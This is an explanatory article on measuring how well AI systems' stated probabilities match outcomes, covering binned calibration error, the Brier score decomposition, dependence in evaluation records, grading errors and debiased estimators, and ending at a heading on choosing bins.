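# Measuring the calibration of an AI system's stated probabilities from limited and dependent data

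## What calibration means and what a finite record can show

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days for which it gave a 30% chance of rain. An AI system is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it marks as 80% likely to be correct. The idea developed in meteorology, where people had argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950) then proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

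Calibration has become a pressing question again because language models will state a probability when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state a probability for each answer. These stated probabilities usually matched accuracy better than probabilities estimated by sampling the same models repeatedly. Developers can use stated probabilities to decide which answers to act on and which to send to a person for review. Whether that use is justified depends on how the probabilities compare with outcomes, and the record of outcomes is always limited.

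### Definitions

The stated probability, p, is the number between 0 and 1 that a system assigns to an answer or event. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the answer was correct or the event happened, and 0 if not. A row is one stated probability and its outcome, and the row's residual is Y − p. If p is 0.9 for an answer, the residual is 0.1 if the answer is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. Neither residual is zero, so a single row can't show that a system is calibrated. Only averages over many rows can provide evidence of that.

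When p is confidence in an answer, a negative average residual means overconfidence. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on terminal tasks, subtracts the success rate from the confidence, so a positive value means overconfidence.

The calibration function is the true frequency of Y = 1 among all cases in which the system states p. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes it as a conditional probability:

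π(p) = P(Y = 1 | p)

Calibration means that π(p) = p for every probability p the system states. If π(0.8) is 0.7, the system is overconfident at 0.8. The calibration error is the average distance between π(p) and p, either absolute, E|π(p) − p|, or squared, E[(π(p) − p)²].

Nobody observes π directly. The usual estimate of the absolute error is the binned ECE, short for expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the rows into bins by p, takes the mean residual of each bin, drops its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to their size:

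binned ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |mean of Y in bin k − mean of p in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of rows in bin k and N is the total number of rows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) uses the name ECE for a different formula, which weights each bin by its width on the probability scale instead of its share of the rows. Binned ECE tends to be too high when the bins hold few rows.

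### A reliability diagram in words

A reliability diagram plots each of the same bins as a point, with the mean stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes equal to 1 on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each conjecture before trying to settle them. An audit removed 13 entries, some already solved and some badly posed, which left 87.

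| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | −0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | −0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | −0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | −0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | −0.900 |

All five points sit far below the diagonal. They rise from left to right except for the last, which rests on one problem and so provides almost no evidence. The stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but the model found 9. The binned ECE is 0.513. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals, up to rounding, the gap between the mean stated probability of 0.617 and the solution rate of 0.103. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the binned ECE is larger than that gap, because the residuals cancel in the overall average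 but not in the binned ECE.

The model kept only problems it rated at 0.50 or above, so the diagram has no points below 0.50. A record can show calibration only at the probabilities the system stated, and only for the kinds of cases it encountered.

### Accuracy and discrimination are different things

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and two systems can have the same accuracy and quite different calibration. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran on several models, GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 were each right on 97.1% of 102 rows. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% on average and Fable 5 stated 89.3%. Their mean residuals were therefore about −0.01 and +0.08: equally accurate, but Fable 5 was underconfident on this quiz. (Averages this coarse can't show whether either system was calibrated at each value it stated.)

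Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. The conjecture forecasts were badly calibrated, but their AUROC was 0.714, so they were still somewhat useful for deciding which problem to try first.

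A system that is right 81% of the time and assigns a probability of 0.81 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, with a binned ECE of zero, but no one can use those probabilities to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always states 50% confidence. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful.

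Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of scoring the answers of a small model that was right on 81% of 10,705 questions. One method had the model state its own confidence, and another used a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state. The stated confidence had a much lower binned expected calibration error (ECE), 0.07 against 0.22, because it clustered near the overall accuracy. But no cut-off on the stated confidence could select a group of answers that was at least 90% correct, while a cut-off on the classifier's score selected 62% of all answers at 95% accuracy.

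An evaluator who compared these two methods by binned ECE alone would choose the wrong one for most purposes. The classifier's miscalibration was also easier to fix than the other method's weaker ranking. Rescaling the classifier's scores without changing their order cut its binned ECE to 0.006, but no such rescaling can improve a ranking.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared residual:

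Brier = (1/N) Σ (Y − p)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a score of zero means the forecaster was certain about every outcome and right every time. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the number, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging, and a forecaster who states anything other than an honest best estimate does expect a worse score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

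In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra compactly. Suppose every row in bin k has the same stated probability pₖ, a share qₖ of those rows have Y = 1, and the bin holds a share wₖ of all rows. The rows with Y = 1 each contribute (1 − pₖ)² and the others pₖ², so the bin's average is

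qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first term on the right is the squared miss of the stated probability. The second is the scatter that remains even when the stated probability is exactly right. Averaged over bins, that scatter equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall share of rows with Y = 1. Putting the pieces together:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

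The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability, despite its name, is the squared calibration error as measured with the bins, so lower is better. Resolution is larger when the fraction of correct answers varies more between bins, and it is subtracted, which lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency ȳ, not on the system's probabilities. If a system always states ȳ, its reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty.

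Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a more practical interpretation of reliability and resolution, based on recalibrating the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of its bin. Reliability is how much this recalibration improves the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of ȳ.

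For the 87 conjectures, the five bands give a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. These combine to a Brier score of 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351, and the small difference arises because stated probabilities vary a little inside each band. Most of the score comes from miscalibration. Recalibrating would lower the score to about 0.083, barely better than the 0.093 from always forecasting 10.3%, and even that small advantage depends on frequencies estimated from nine successes.

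The split also shows why a single summary score can mislead. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbal confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions put to small Qwen models. Verbal confidence had about half the binned ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better (lower) Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Evaluators should therefore report resolution or AUROC alongside calibration error. A Brier score alone is not enough, because better resolution can offset worse calibration.

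### Independent draws, and why AI records seldom consist of them

Even a perfectly calibrated system's success rate will rarely match its stated probabilities exactly. Take 100 answers, each with a stated probability of 0.8. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use this case to explain why we should ask whether the number of successes differs from 80 by more than chance would produce. If the answers are independent, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A count of 76 or 84 would then be ordinary, while 60 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

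That calculation treats the rows as independent draws from a fixed process. "Fixed process" means that one unchanging system, with one way of asking, meets cases from one unchanging population. "Independent" means that learning the residual of one row gives no help in predicting the residual of another. Siegert's variance formulas for the parts of the Brier score rest on the same assumption, as do most textbook error bars. Records of AI outputs depart from it in several ways:

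- Repeated sampling: evaluators often ask the same question many times, and when Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question, 61% of the responses belonged to questions the model got right every time or wrong every time.
- Shared sources: several questions may draw on the same material, as in Sánchez's main test, where all 41 questions concern one synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents.
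- Shared causes: one event or one idea can decide several outcomes together, as when a single line of argument settled three linked conjectures for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.
- Sequence: forecasts made one after another can inherit each other's luck, much as an unusually warm day in Dresden tends to follow another in the temperature record that Siegert analyses.
- Change: the system or its questions may shift during the measurement, and the model that Alves and Vermeersch tested fell from 81% accuracy to 65% on six datasets new to the scoring methods.

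When ten answers are all right or all wrong together, the average residual varies more by chance, but the dependence alone does not bias it. An error bar computed as if the answers were independent will therefore usually be too narrow. Change over time is a further problem, because there may no longer be a single calibration function to estimate.

### An invented evaluation

In a simple example, an evaluator writes five questions about each of 40 documents, for 200 questions in all. The system answers every question ten times and states a probability with each answer, so the record has 200 × 10 = 2,000 rows.

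One bin of the reliability diagram holds 400 of these rows, made up of all ten answers to each of 40 questions. These questions do not necessarily come one from each of the 40 documents. The mean stated probability in the bin is 0.85, so a calibrated system would be expected to get 340 of the 400 answers right. This system got 312 right, or 78%, which gives a mean residual of −0.07.

The system gave 28 fewer correct answers in this bin than its stated probabilities imply. How strongly this suggests overconfidence depends on whether the bin amounts to 400 independent trials or closer to 40.

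## Deciding which probability and which population to measure

The mean residual of −0.07 in the invented evaluation depends on several choices. The evaluator used the probability the system wrote beside each answer, treated every reply as a row of data, and asked one set of questions with one prompt. Changing any of these choices can change the measured calibration error for the same model, and later statistical analysis cannot correct for measuring the wrong probability or population.

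### Where the probability comes from

An evaluator can get a probability from a language model in three common ways. The simplest is to ask the model to state one, such as "85%", with its answer. The second is to read the token probabilities. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some providers let users see these values. The third is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) adds two more families of methods, both of which train or compute a separate score, as Alves and Vermeersch did with their classifier.

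A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its token probabilities. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between the two in two models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared both measures on the same rows. Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.50 with token probabilities and 0.78 with stated confidence.

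*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why stated confidence can differ from token probabilities. In Gemma 3 27B, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The model's internal state at the line break just after the answer explained a further 38%. Copying that state from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Stated confidence therefore seems to come from a separate assessment of the answer, and token probabilities are a poor substitute for it.

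Even asking the model can be done in more than one way. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and kept 99. They compared a probability written with the answer, a probability requested in a second call, and the share of three further answers that matched the original. The binned ECE was:

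| Source of the probability | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the answer | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Requested in a second call | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three further answers | 0.064 | 0.144 |

Each model made fewer than ten errors, so most of these differences are uncertain. The difference for DeepSeek's second call is harder to attribute to chance, because its stated probabilities averaged 0.776 and 90.9% of its answers were correct.

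A model can also state a probability before it answers. That probability applies to whatever answer the model then gives, so the evaluator should compare it with the success rate over repeated answers. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, estimate this rate by sampling several answers from the same evidence and averaging their grades. They also point out that when a model writes "80%", it has also assigned some probability to writing "80%", and it is unclear which number to trust. They therefore use the model's token probability of choosing to answer instead of asking for more information. Before any training, neither stated nor token probabilities were reliably better. On hospital cases, Kimi K2.6 had a better Brier score with stated probabilities (0.131 against 0.219), but on medical exam questions Qwen3.8-27B had a better score with token probabilities (0.143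 against 0.174).

The best guide to which probability to measure is how people will use it. If a product shows users the probability the model writes, the evaluator should test that probability, even if one from another source would look better calibrated.

### Agreement between sampled answers

Measuring agreement among a model's answers doesn't require the model to state a probability, but it does require a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Sem-ECE, which samples many answers to a question, has a judge model group them by meaning, and uses the groups' shares as probabilities. The method is meant to estimate the true probability of the model's most likely answer, meaning the share that answer would have among unlimited samples.

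The obvious way to estimate the probability of a model's most likely answer is to sample n answers and report the share of the most common one. This estimate is too high on average. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time. In ten samples, one answer will usually be ahead by chance, and the estimate is the share of whichever is ahead, so it averages 0.62 although the true probability is 0.50. In general, the expected value of the largest of several noisy shares is at least as great as the largest of their expected values.

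To remove this bias, Wang, Xiao and colleagues choose the most common answer in one block of samples and measure its share in a separate, held-out block. Because the held-out samples were not used to choose the answer, this share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability. But the most common answer in the first block is sometimes not the model's most likely answer, and then the held-out share is, on average, too low as an estimate of the most likely answer's probability, which was the original target.

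With two possible answers, ten samples in each block and ties settled by a coin flip, the average estimates are:

| True probability of the likelier answer | Same ten samples | Ten held-out samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the middle row the downward bias is slightly larger than the upward one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues derive when this happens. Let s be the sum of the probabilities of the top two answers, and let m be the gap between them divided by √(s/n). For close contests and large n,

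upward bias ≈ √(s/n) · [φ(m) − m·Φ(−m)]

downward bias ≈ √(s/n) · m·Φ(−m)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The two are equal when m is about 0.61. With 50 samples and s near 1, that is a gap of about 0.09 between the top two answers. Below that gap the held-out estimate has the smaller bias. Above it the same-sample estimate does, until one answer is so far ahead that both biases vanish.

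The experiments tested gpt-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large on three sets of questions: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and PopQA (questions about obscure subjects). Each model answered each question 50 times. The same-sample estimate used all 50 answers, while the held-out estimate split them into random halves of 25 and averaged over ten splits. Binned ECE was 0.006 to 0.020 lower for the held-out estimate than for the same-sample estimate in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The held-out estimate's ECE was also lower than that of the models' stated probabilities in 12 of the 15. For gpt-5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, ECE was 0.452 for the held-out estimate, 0.470 for the same-sample estimate and 0.680 for the stated probabilities.

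An estimator with a lower ECE is not necessarily better. These models were overconfident, so a method that reports lower confidence will tend to get a lower ECE even when the confidence it reports is below the true value. Varying the number of samples gives better support for the theory. As the number rose from 10 to 50, the two estimates approached each other from opposite sides, as the formulas predict.

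Both biases are also small compared with the remaining error, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 with the held-out estimate. Much of this error arises because models often repeat the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 but an accuracy of 0.482, and its stated probabilities had a lower ECE than its agreement did (0.203 against 0.345). Meyer and colleagues found the same on a small scale. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake.

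The upward bias is a measurement error only if the evaluator is trying to measure the probability of the model's most likely answer. Some products sample ten answers, return the most common one and display its share of the ten. That share is the product's stated probability, so the evaluator should count its upward bias as real miscalibration.

### One reply or an average of several

When an AI system answers a question ten times and states a probability each time, the evaluator can keep the ten probabilities as separate rows or average them into one. Averaging can change calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts of the same event is always uncalibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight.

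For example, suppose two independent clues bear on an event, and each is favourable half the time. The event happens with probability 0.9 if both clues are favourable, 0.5 if one is and 0.1 if neither is. A forecaster who sees only one clue should state 0.7 when it is favourable, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.3 when it is not. Two such forecasters, each seeing a different clue, are both calibrated. Their average is not:

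| Favourable clues | Share of cases | Average forecast | Frequency of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average forecast is underconfident, with an absolute calibration error of 0.1. Its Brier score is still better than either forecaster's (0.19 against 0.21) because it uses both clues.

The general reason takes one line of algebra. Let P = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are both calibrated. Then

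E[(Y − P)·P] = w(1 − w) · E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

If P were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is zero only when the two forecasts always agree or one of them has no weight. In the example both sides equal 0.02. Ranjan and Gneiting correct for this by recalibrating the average with a curve based on the beta distribution. A follow-up, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), covers forecasts of a whole distribution and finds that averaging tends to increase their spread.

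The result applies directly when an evaluator fixes one answer and asks the model several times how likely it is to be right. If the replies differ, single replies and their average can't both be calibrated. Averaging may help when single replies are too extreme, but it can't remove general overconfidence because it leaves the overall mean unchanged. In the invented bin, averaging the ten probabilities for each of the 40 questions still gives a mean of 0.85, while 78% of the answers are correct.

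When the answers differ, the evaluator also has to choose an outcome to compare with the average probability, such as whether the most common answer is correct or what share of the ten answers are correct. Either way, the probability now describes the question more than any particular answer, and calibration alone does not show which of the two a probability describes. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One estimator gave every answer its question's true success rate, regardless of what the answer said. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, yet it could not separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Most of the ten real methods they tested on 11 models also changed their estimates only slightly when an answer's meaning changed.

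### How much stated confidence moves

The choice between one reply and an average matters more when the replies vary more. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in the same trivia answers in two runs. The ratings correlated at 0.63, so one set accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other. The second run's prompt differed in that it showed the model its earlier answer and placed the confidence instructions elsewhere. Because the model always chose its most likely next token, these changes probably explain more of the disagreement than random sampling does.

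*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that when a model was asked repeatedly for a confidence rating on the same question, the amount of variation depended heavily on the question set. For Claude, the standard deviation within a question averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A standard deviation of 0.127 is enough to scatter the ratings for one question over several bins of a reliability diagram.

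The wording of a prompt can change the stated probability even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same fixed answers with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The stated probability changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tests stability by requiring a correlation of at least 0.60 between three ways of asking, and concludes that stated confidence is not a stable property of the models studied.

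Xia and colleagues, by contrast, report that most confidence methods are robust to rewording. The two findings are compatible because Xia and colleagues define robustness as one minus the average standard deviation across prompts, so even the largest shift that Meyer and colleagues found would score about 0.96. A shift that looks small on that scale can still change which answers a product sends for review.

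A calibration result from one prompt applies only to the model with that prompt. This is enough for a product with a fixed prompt, as long as the evaluator uses that exact wording. If users will phrase their own requests, the evaluator should measure calibration on a sample of realistic prompts and average the results.

### These questions or questions like them

If a claim is only about the 40 questions in the hypothetical bin, its only random uncertainty comes from variation in the system's replies, and collecting more replies per question would nearly eliminate it. A claim about similar questions is also uncertain because it depends on which 40 questions the evaluator happened to write. Adding questions would reduce that uncertainty, but collecting more replies to the same 40 would not.

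Evaluators usually want the broader claim, so they should say what counts as similar. More questions about the same 40 documents are one population, and questions about new documents are another. Differences in task design add further variation. The calibration function can differ between populations, so a change in the mix of questions can alter the result even if the system stays the same. In the invented evaluation, the target is single replies to the same kind of question about the same kind of document, with one fixed prompt.

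Comparisons between systems also need a common population. In the main results of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, the PopQA figure for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 499 questions, while those for the other four models cover about 2,000 each. These counts include only questions that were successfully grouped and graded. For paired comparisons on PopQA, the researchers used the 466 questions common to all five models, which is the safer basis for ranking.

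### Replies with no readable probability

Some replies contain no probability that a program can read, because the model left it out, wrote a phrase instead of a number, or declined to answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats this as a separate failure from miscalibration, and its confidence averages include only prompt variants with a readable probability in at least 80% of replies.

Dropping the unreadable replies is safe only if they resemble the rest. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the probability was unreadable for 18.8% of correct answers but only 10.1% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a system that is right 78% of the time would seem to be right 76% of the time in the remaining replies, so it would look more overconfident than it is. The study's main finding was that the models nearly always stated maximum confidence,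 and a check on the missing replies changed the share of such statements only from 91.7% to 92.7%.

Replacing unreadable probabilities with a fixed value can also distort the result. Wang, Xiao and colleagues set them all to 1.0 before averaging the 50 replies to each question. With overconfident models, this raises the measured error of stated confidence, which makes the agreement-based methods in the comparison look better.

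A more cautious approach is to report the missing share separately for right and wrong answers and to compute the mean residual twice, once with the missing probabilities set to 0 and once with them set to 1. If 5% are missing, the mean stated probability can differ by five percentage points between the two calculations. That is most of the seven-point gap in the invented evaluation, so a modest missing share can leave a conclusion in doubt.

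### Errors in the correctness labels

The outcome Y is itself a measurement. Meyer and colleagues first graded answers by matching them to a list of accepted strings. This method marked "Hazell" wrong because the list had "James Hazell". They then inspected every answer marked wrong, corrected seven grades and excluded one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet, and apparent calibration improved substantially, because a correct, high-confidence answer looks like overconfidence when it is mistakenly marked wrong. They did not inspect the answers marked correct, so apart from the exclusion, the audit could only raise accuracy.

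Human graders disagree too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two graders gave the same correctness label to 92.5% of 120 replies. Questions can also be flawed. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired such questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the models' average confidence on them rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. A flawed question can therefore affect both the stated probability and the outcome.

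Many evaluators now have another language model grade the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how the judge's errors affect measured accuracy. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it marks right) and q₀ its specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). Then

share marked right = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

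Suppose the system in the invented evaluation were perfectly calibrated in its bin, with a true accuracy of 0.85, and a judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. The share marked right would be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The judge's errors alone could thus account for the whole residual of −0.07. In the invented evaluation, all labels are assumed to be correct and all probabilities readable, to keep this problem separate from dependence.

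The Rogan-Gladen correction solves the equation for θ:

θ = (share marked right + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the correction gives 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85, as it should. The evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also graded, and a small denominator magnifies any error in those estimates. The evaluator also can't assume that a judge is equally good on every system. On biology questions, Fiedler found a denominator of 0.38 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers and 0.09 when it judged another's. Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other can even reverse which of the two appears more accurate.

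Fiedler also tests a method called PPI++, which takes the average human grade on a subset of answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the full set and its average on that subset. This works better when the judge is weak, but it needs human grades for each model. To measure calibration, the human-graded sample should also cover the whole range of stated probabilities, because a judge may be more lenient towards answers that sound confident, and its error rates could then differ from bin to bin.

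## Estimating calibration error from independent answers

Suppose the evaluator keeps one answer to each of the 200 questions in the invented evaluation and treats the 200 rows as independent. This is a simplification, because the questions still share documents. But even with independent answers, binned ECE tends to overestimate calibration error, and the overestimate is largest when the system is well calibrated.

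### Why a calibrated system scores above zero

If the system is perfectly calibrated and the evaluator sorts the 200 rows into ten bins of 20, the true mean residual of every bin is zero, but the observed mean varies by chance. Each residual has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.8. If the variance is near 0.16 in every bin, each bin's mean residual has a standard error of about √(0.16/20) = 0.089.

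Chance errors will be positive in some bins and negative in others. Binned ECE averages their absolute values, so they can't cancel. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated system is therefore about 0.80 × 0.089 = 0.07.

For K bins of equal size and N rows, with v as the average of p(1 − p), the same reasoning gives

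expected binned ECE of a calibrated system ≈ 0.80 · √(v · K / N)

With v = 0.16, the formula gives these values:

| Rows | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Two evaluators could thus test the same calibrated system and report calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.005. Collecting more rows helps only if each bin gets more of them. If the evaluator keeps narrowing the bins so that the number of rows per bin never grows, the expected measured error of a calibrated system stays above a fixed positive number, however many rows are collected. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call this remaining error a "noise floor".

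Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier. They fitted a curve to an image classifier's confidence scores, drew 200 scores at a time from it, and drew each outcome with exactly the stated probability, so the true calibration error was zero. Over a million repetitions, the usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins was systematically far above zero. In a related simulation with 5,000 rows, it could still be off by two percentage points. They used the root of the mean squared error, which is never smaller than the absolute version. An evaluator can run the same check on any record by keeping the stated probabilities, drawing new outcomes from them many times, and computing the binned ECE each time to see what a calibrated system would have received.

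The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because chance then seldom reverses the sign of a bin's mean residual. Suppose every one of the ten bins has the same true gap, and the residual variance stays at 0.16:

| True gap in every bin | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |

Removing a true error of 0.05 would lower the expected ECE only from 0.08 to 0.07. The evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting 0.07 from every result, because the right correction depends on the unknown true error and on how the stated probabilities are distributed. In one simulation by Roelofs and colleagues with 200 rows, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on that distribution.

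Language models show the same pattern. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the mean ECE of DeepSeek-8B over 100 random subsets of a gender-bias test fell from 0.263 with 50 rows to 0.240 with 500. The fall is small because the model was badly miscalibrated. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but this drop exaggerates the gain in precision because subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share most of their rows.

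### Removing the bias with pairs of rows

Squared calibration error is easier to correct than the absolute version. Take one bin of n rows whose residuals r₁, …, rₙ are independent, with true mean μ and variance v. The obvious estimate of μ² is the square of the observed mean, but its expected value is μ² + v/n. Multiplying out the square shows where the excess comes from:

(Σ rᵢ)² = Σ rᵢ² + (sum of rᵢrⱼ over all i ≠ j)

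A residual multiplied by itself has expected value μ² + v, so these terms carry the noise. A product of residuals from two different rows has expected value μ · μ = μ², because the rows are independent. The debiased estimator keeps only the products of different rows and averages them. There are n(n − 1) such products, so

debiased estimate = (sum of rᵢrⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)) = (mean residual)² − (residual variance) / (n − 1)

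Here the residual variance is the average squared distance of the bin's residuals from their mean. The evaluator computes this for each bin with at least two rows and averages the results, weighting each bin by its size. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses an equivalent correction for systems that state a single value in each bin, and credits it to two meteorological papers from 2012.

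As an example, suppose a system states 0.9 for 20 answers and gets 16 right. The mean residual is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.10, and the residual variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The plain squared estimate is 0.01, which gives 0.10 after taking the root. The debiased estimate is 0.01 − 0.16/19 = 0.0016, which gives 0.04. Most of the apparent error in this bin is no more than chance would produce. Other counts give:

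| Right answers out of 20 | Mean residual | Plain squared estimate | Debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0126 |
| 16 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
| 17 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.0042 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.0000 | −0.0047 |

The debiased estimate can be negative even though a squared error can't. A calibrated system's true error is zero, so an unbiased estimator has to average zero, and any positive estimates must be balanced by negative ones. For example, a calibrated system that states 0.9 on 20 questions gets 17 or 18 right about 48% of the time, and the debiased estimate is negative in both cases.

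The evaluator should therefore combine the bins before taking a root, and should keep negative values when averaging over bins or studies. Setting each negative bin value to zero would bring back the upward bias. A reader can take a negative total as no sign of miscalibration, and Sun and colleagues replace such a total with zero when they build an interval around it.

The debiased estimator also needs less data. Kumar and colleagues studied a system that states B different probabilities about equally often. They proved that estimating its squared calibration error to within half the true value takes a number of rows roughly proportional to B with the plain estimator and to √B with the debiased one. The plain estimator adds up a small upward bias for each stated probability, whereas the debiased estimator's errors partly cancel. All of this requires the two rows in each product to be independent,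 and two answers to the same question usually are not.

### Choosing the bins

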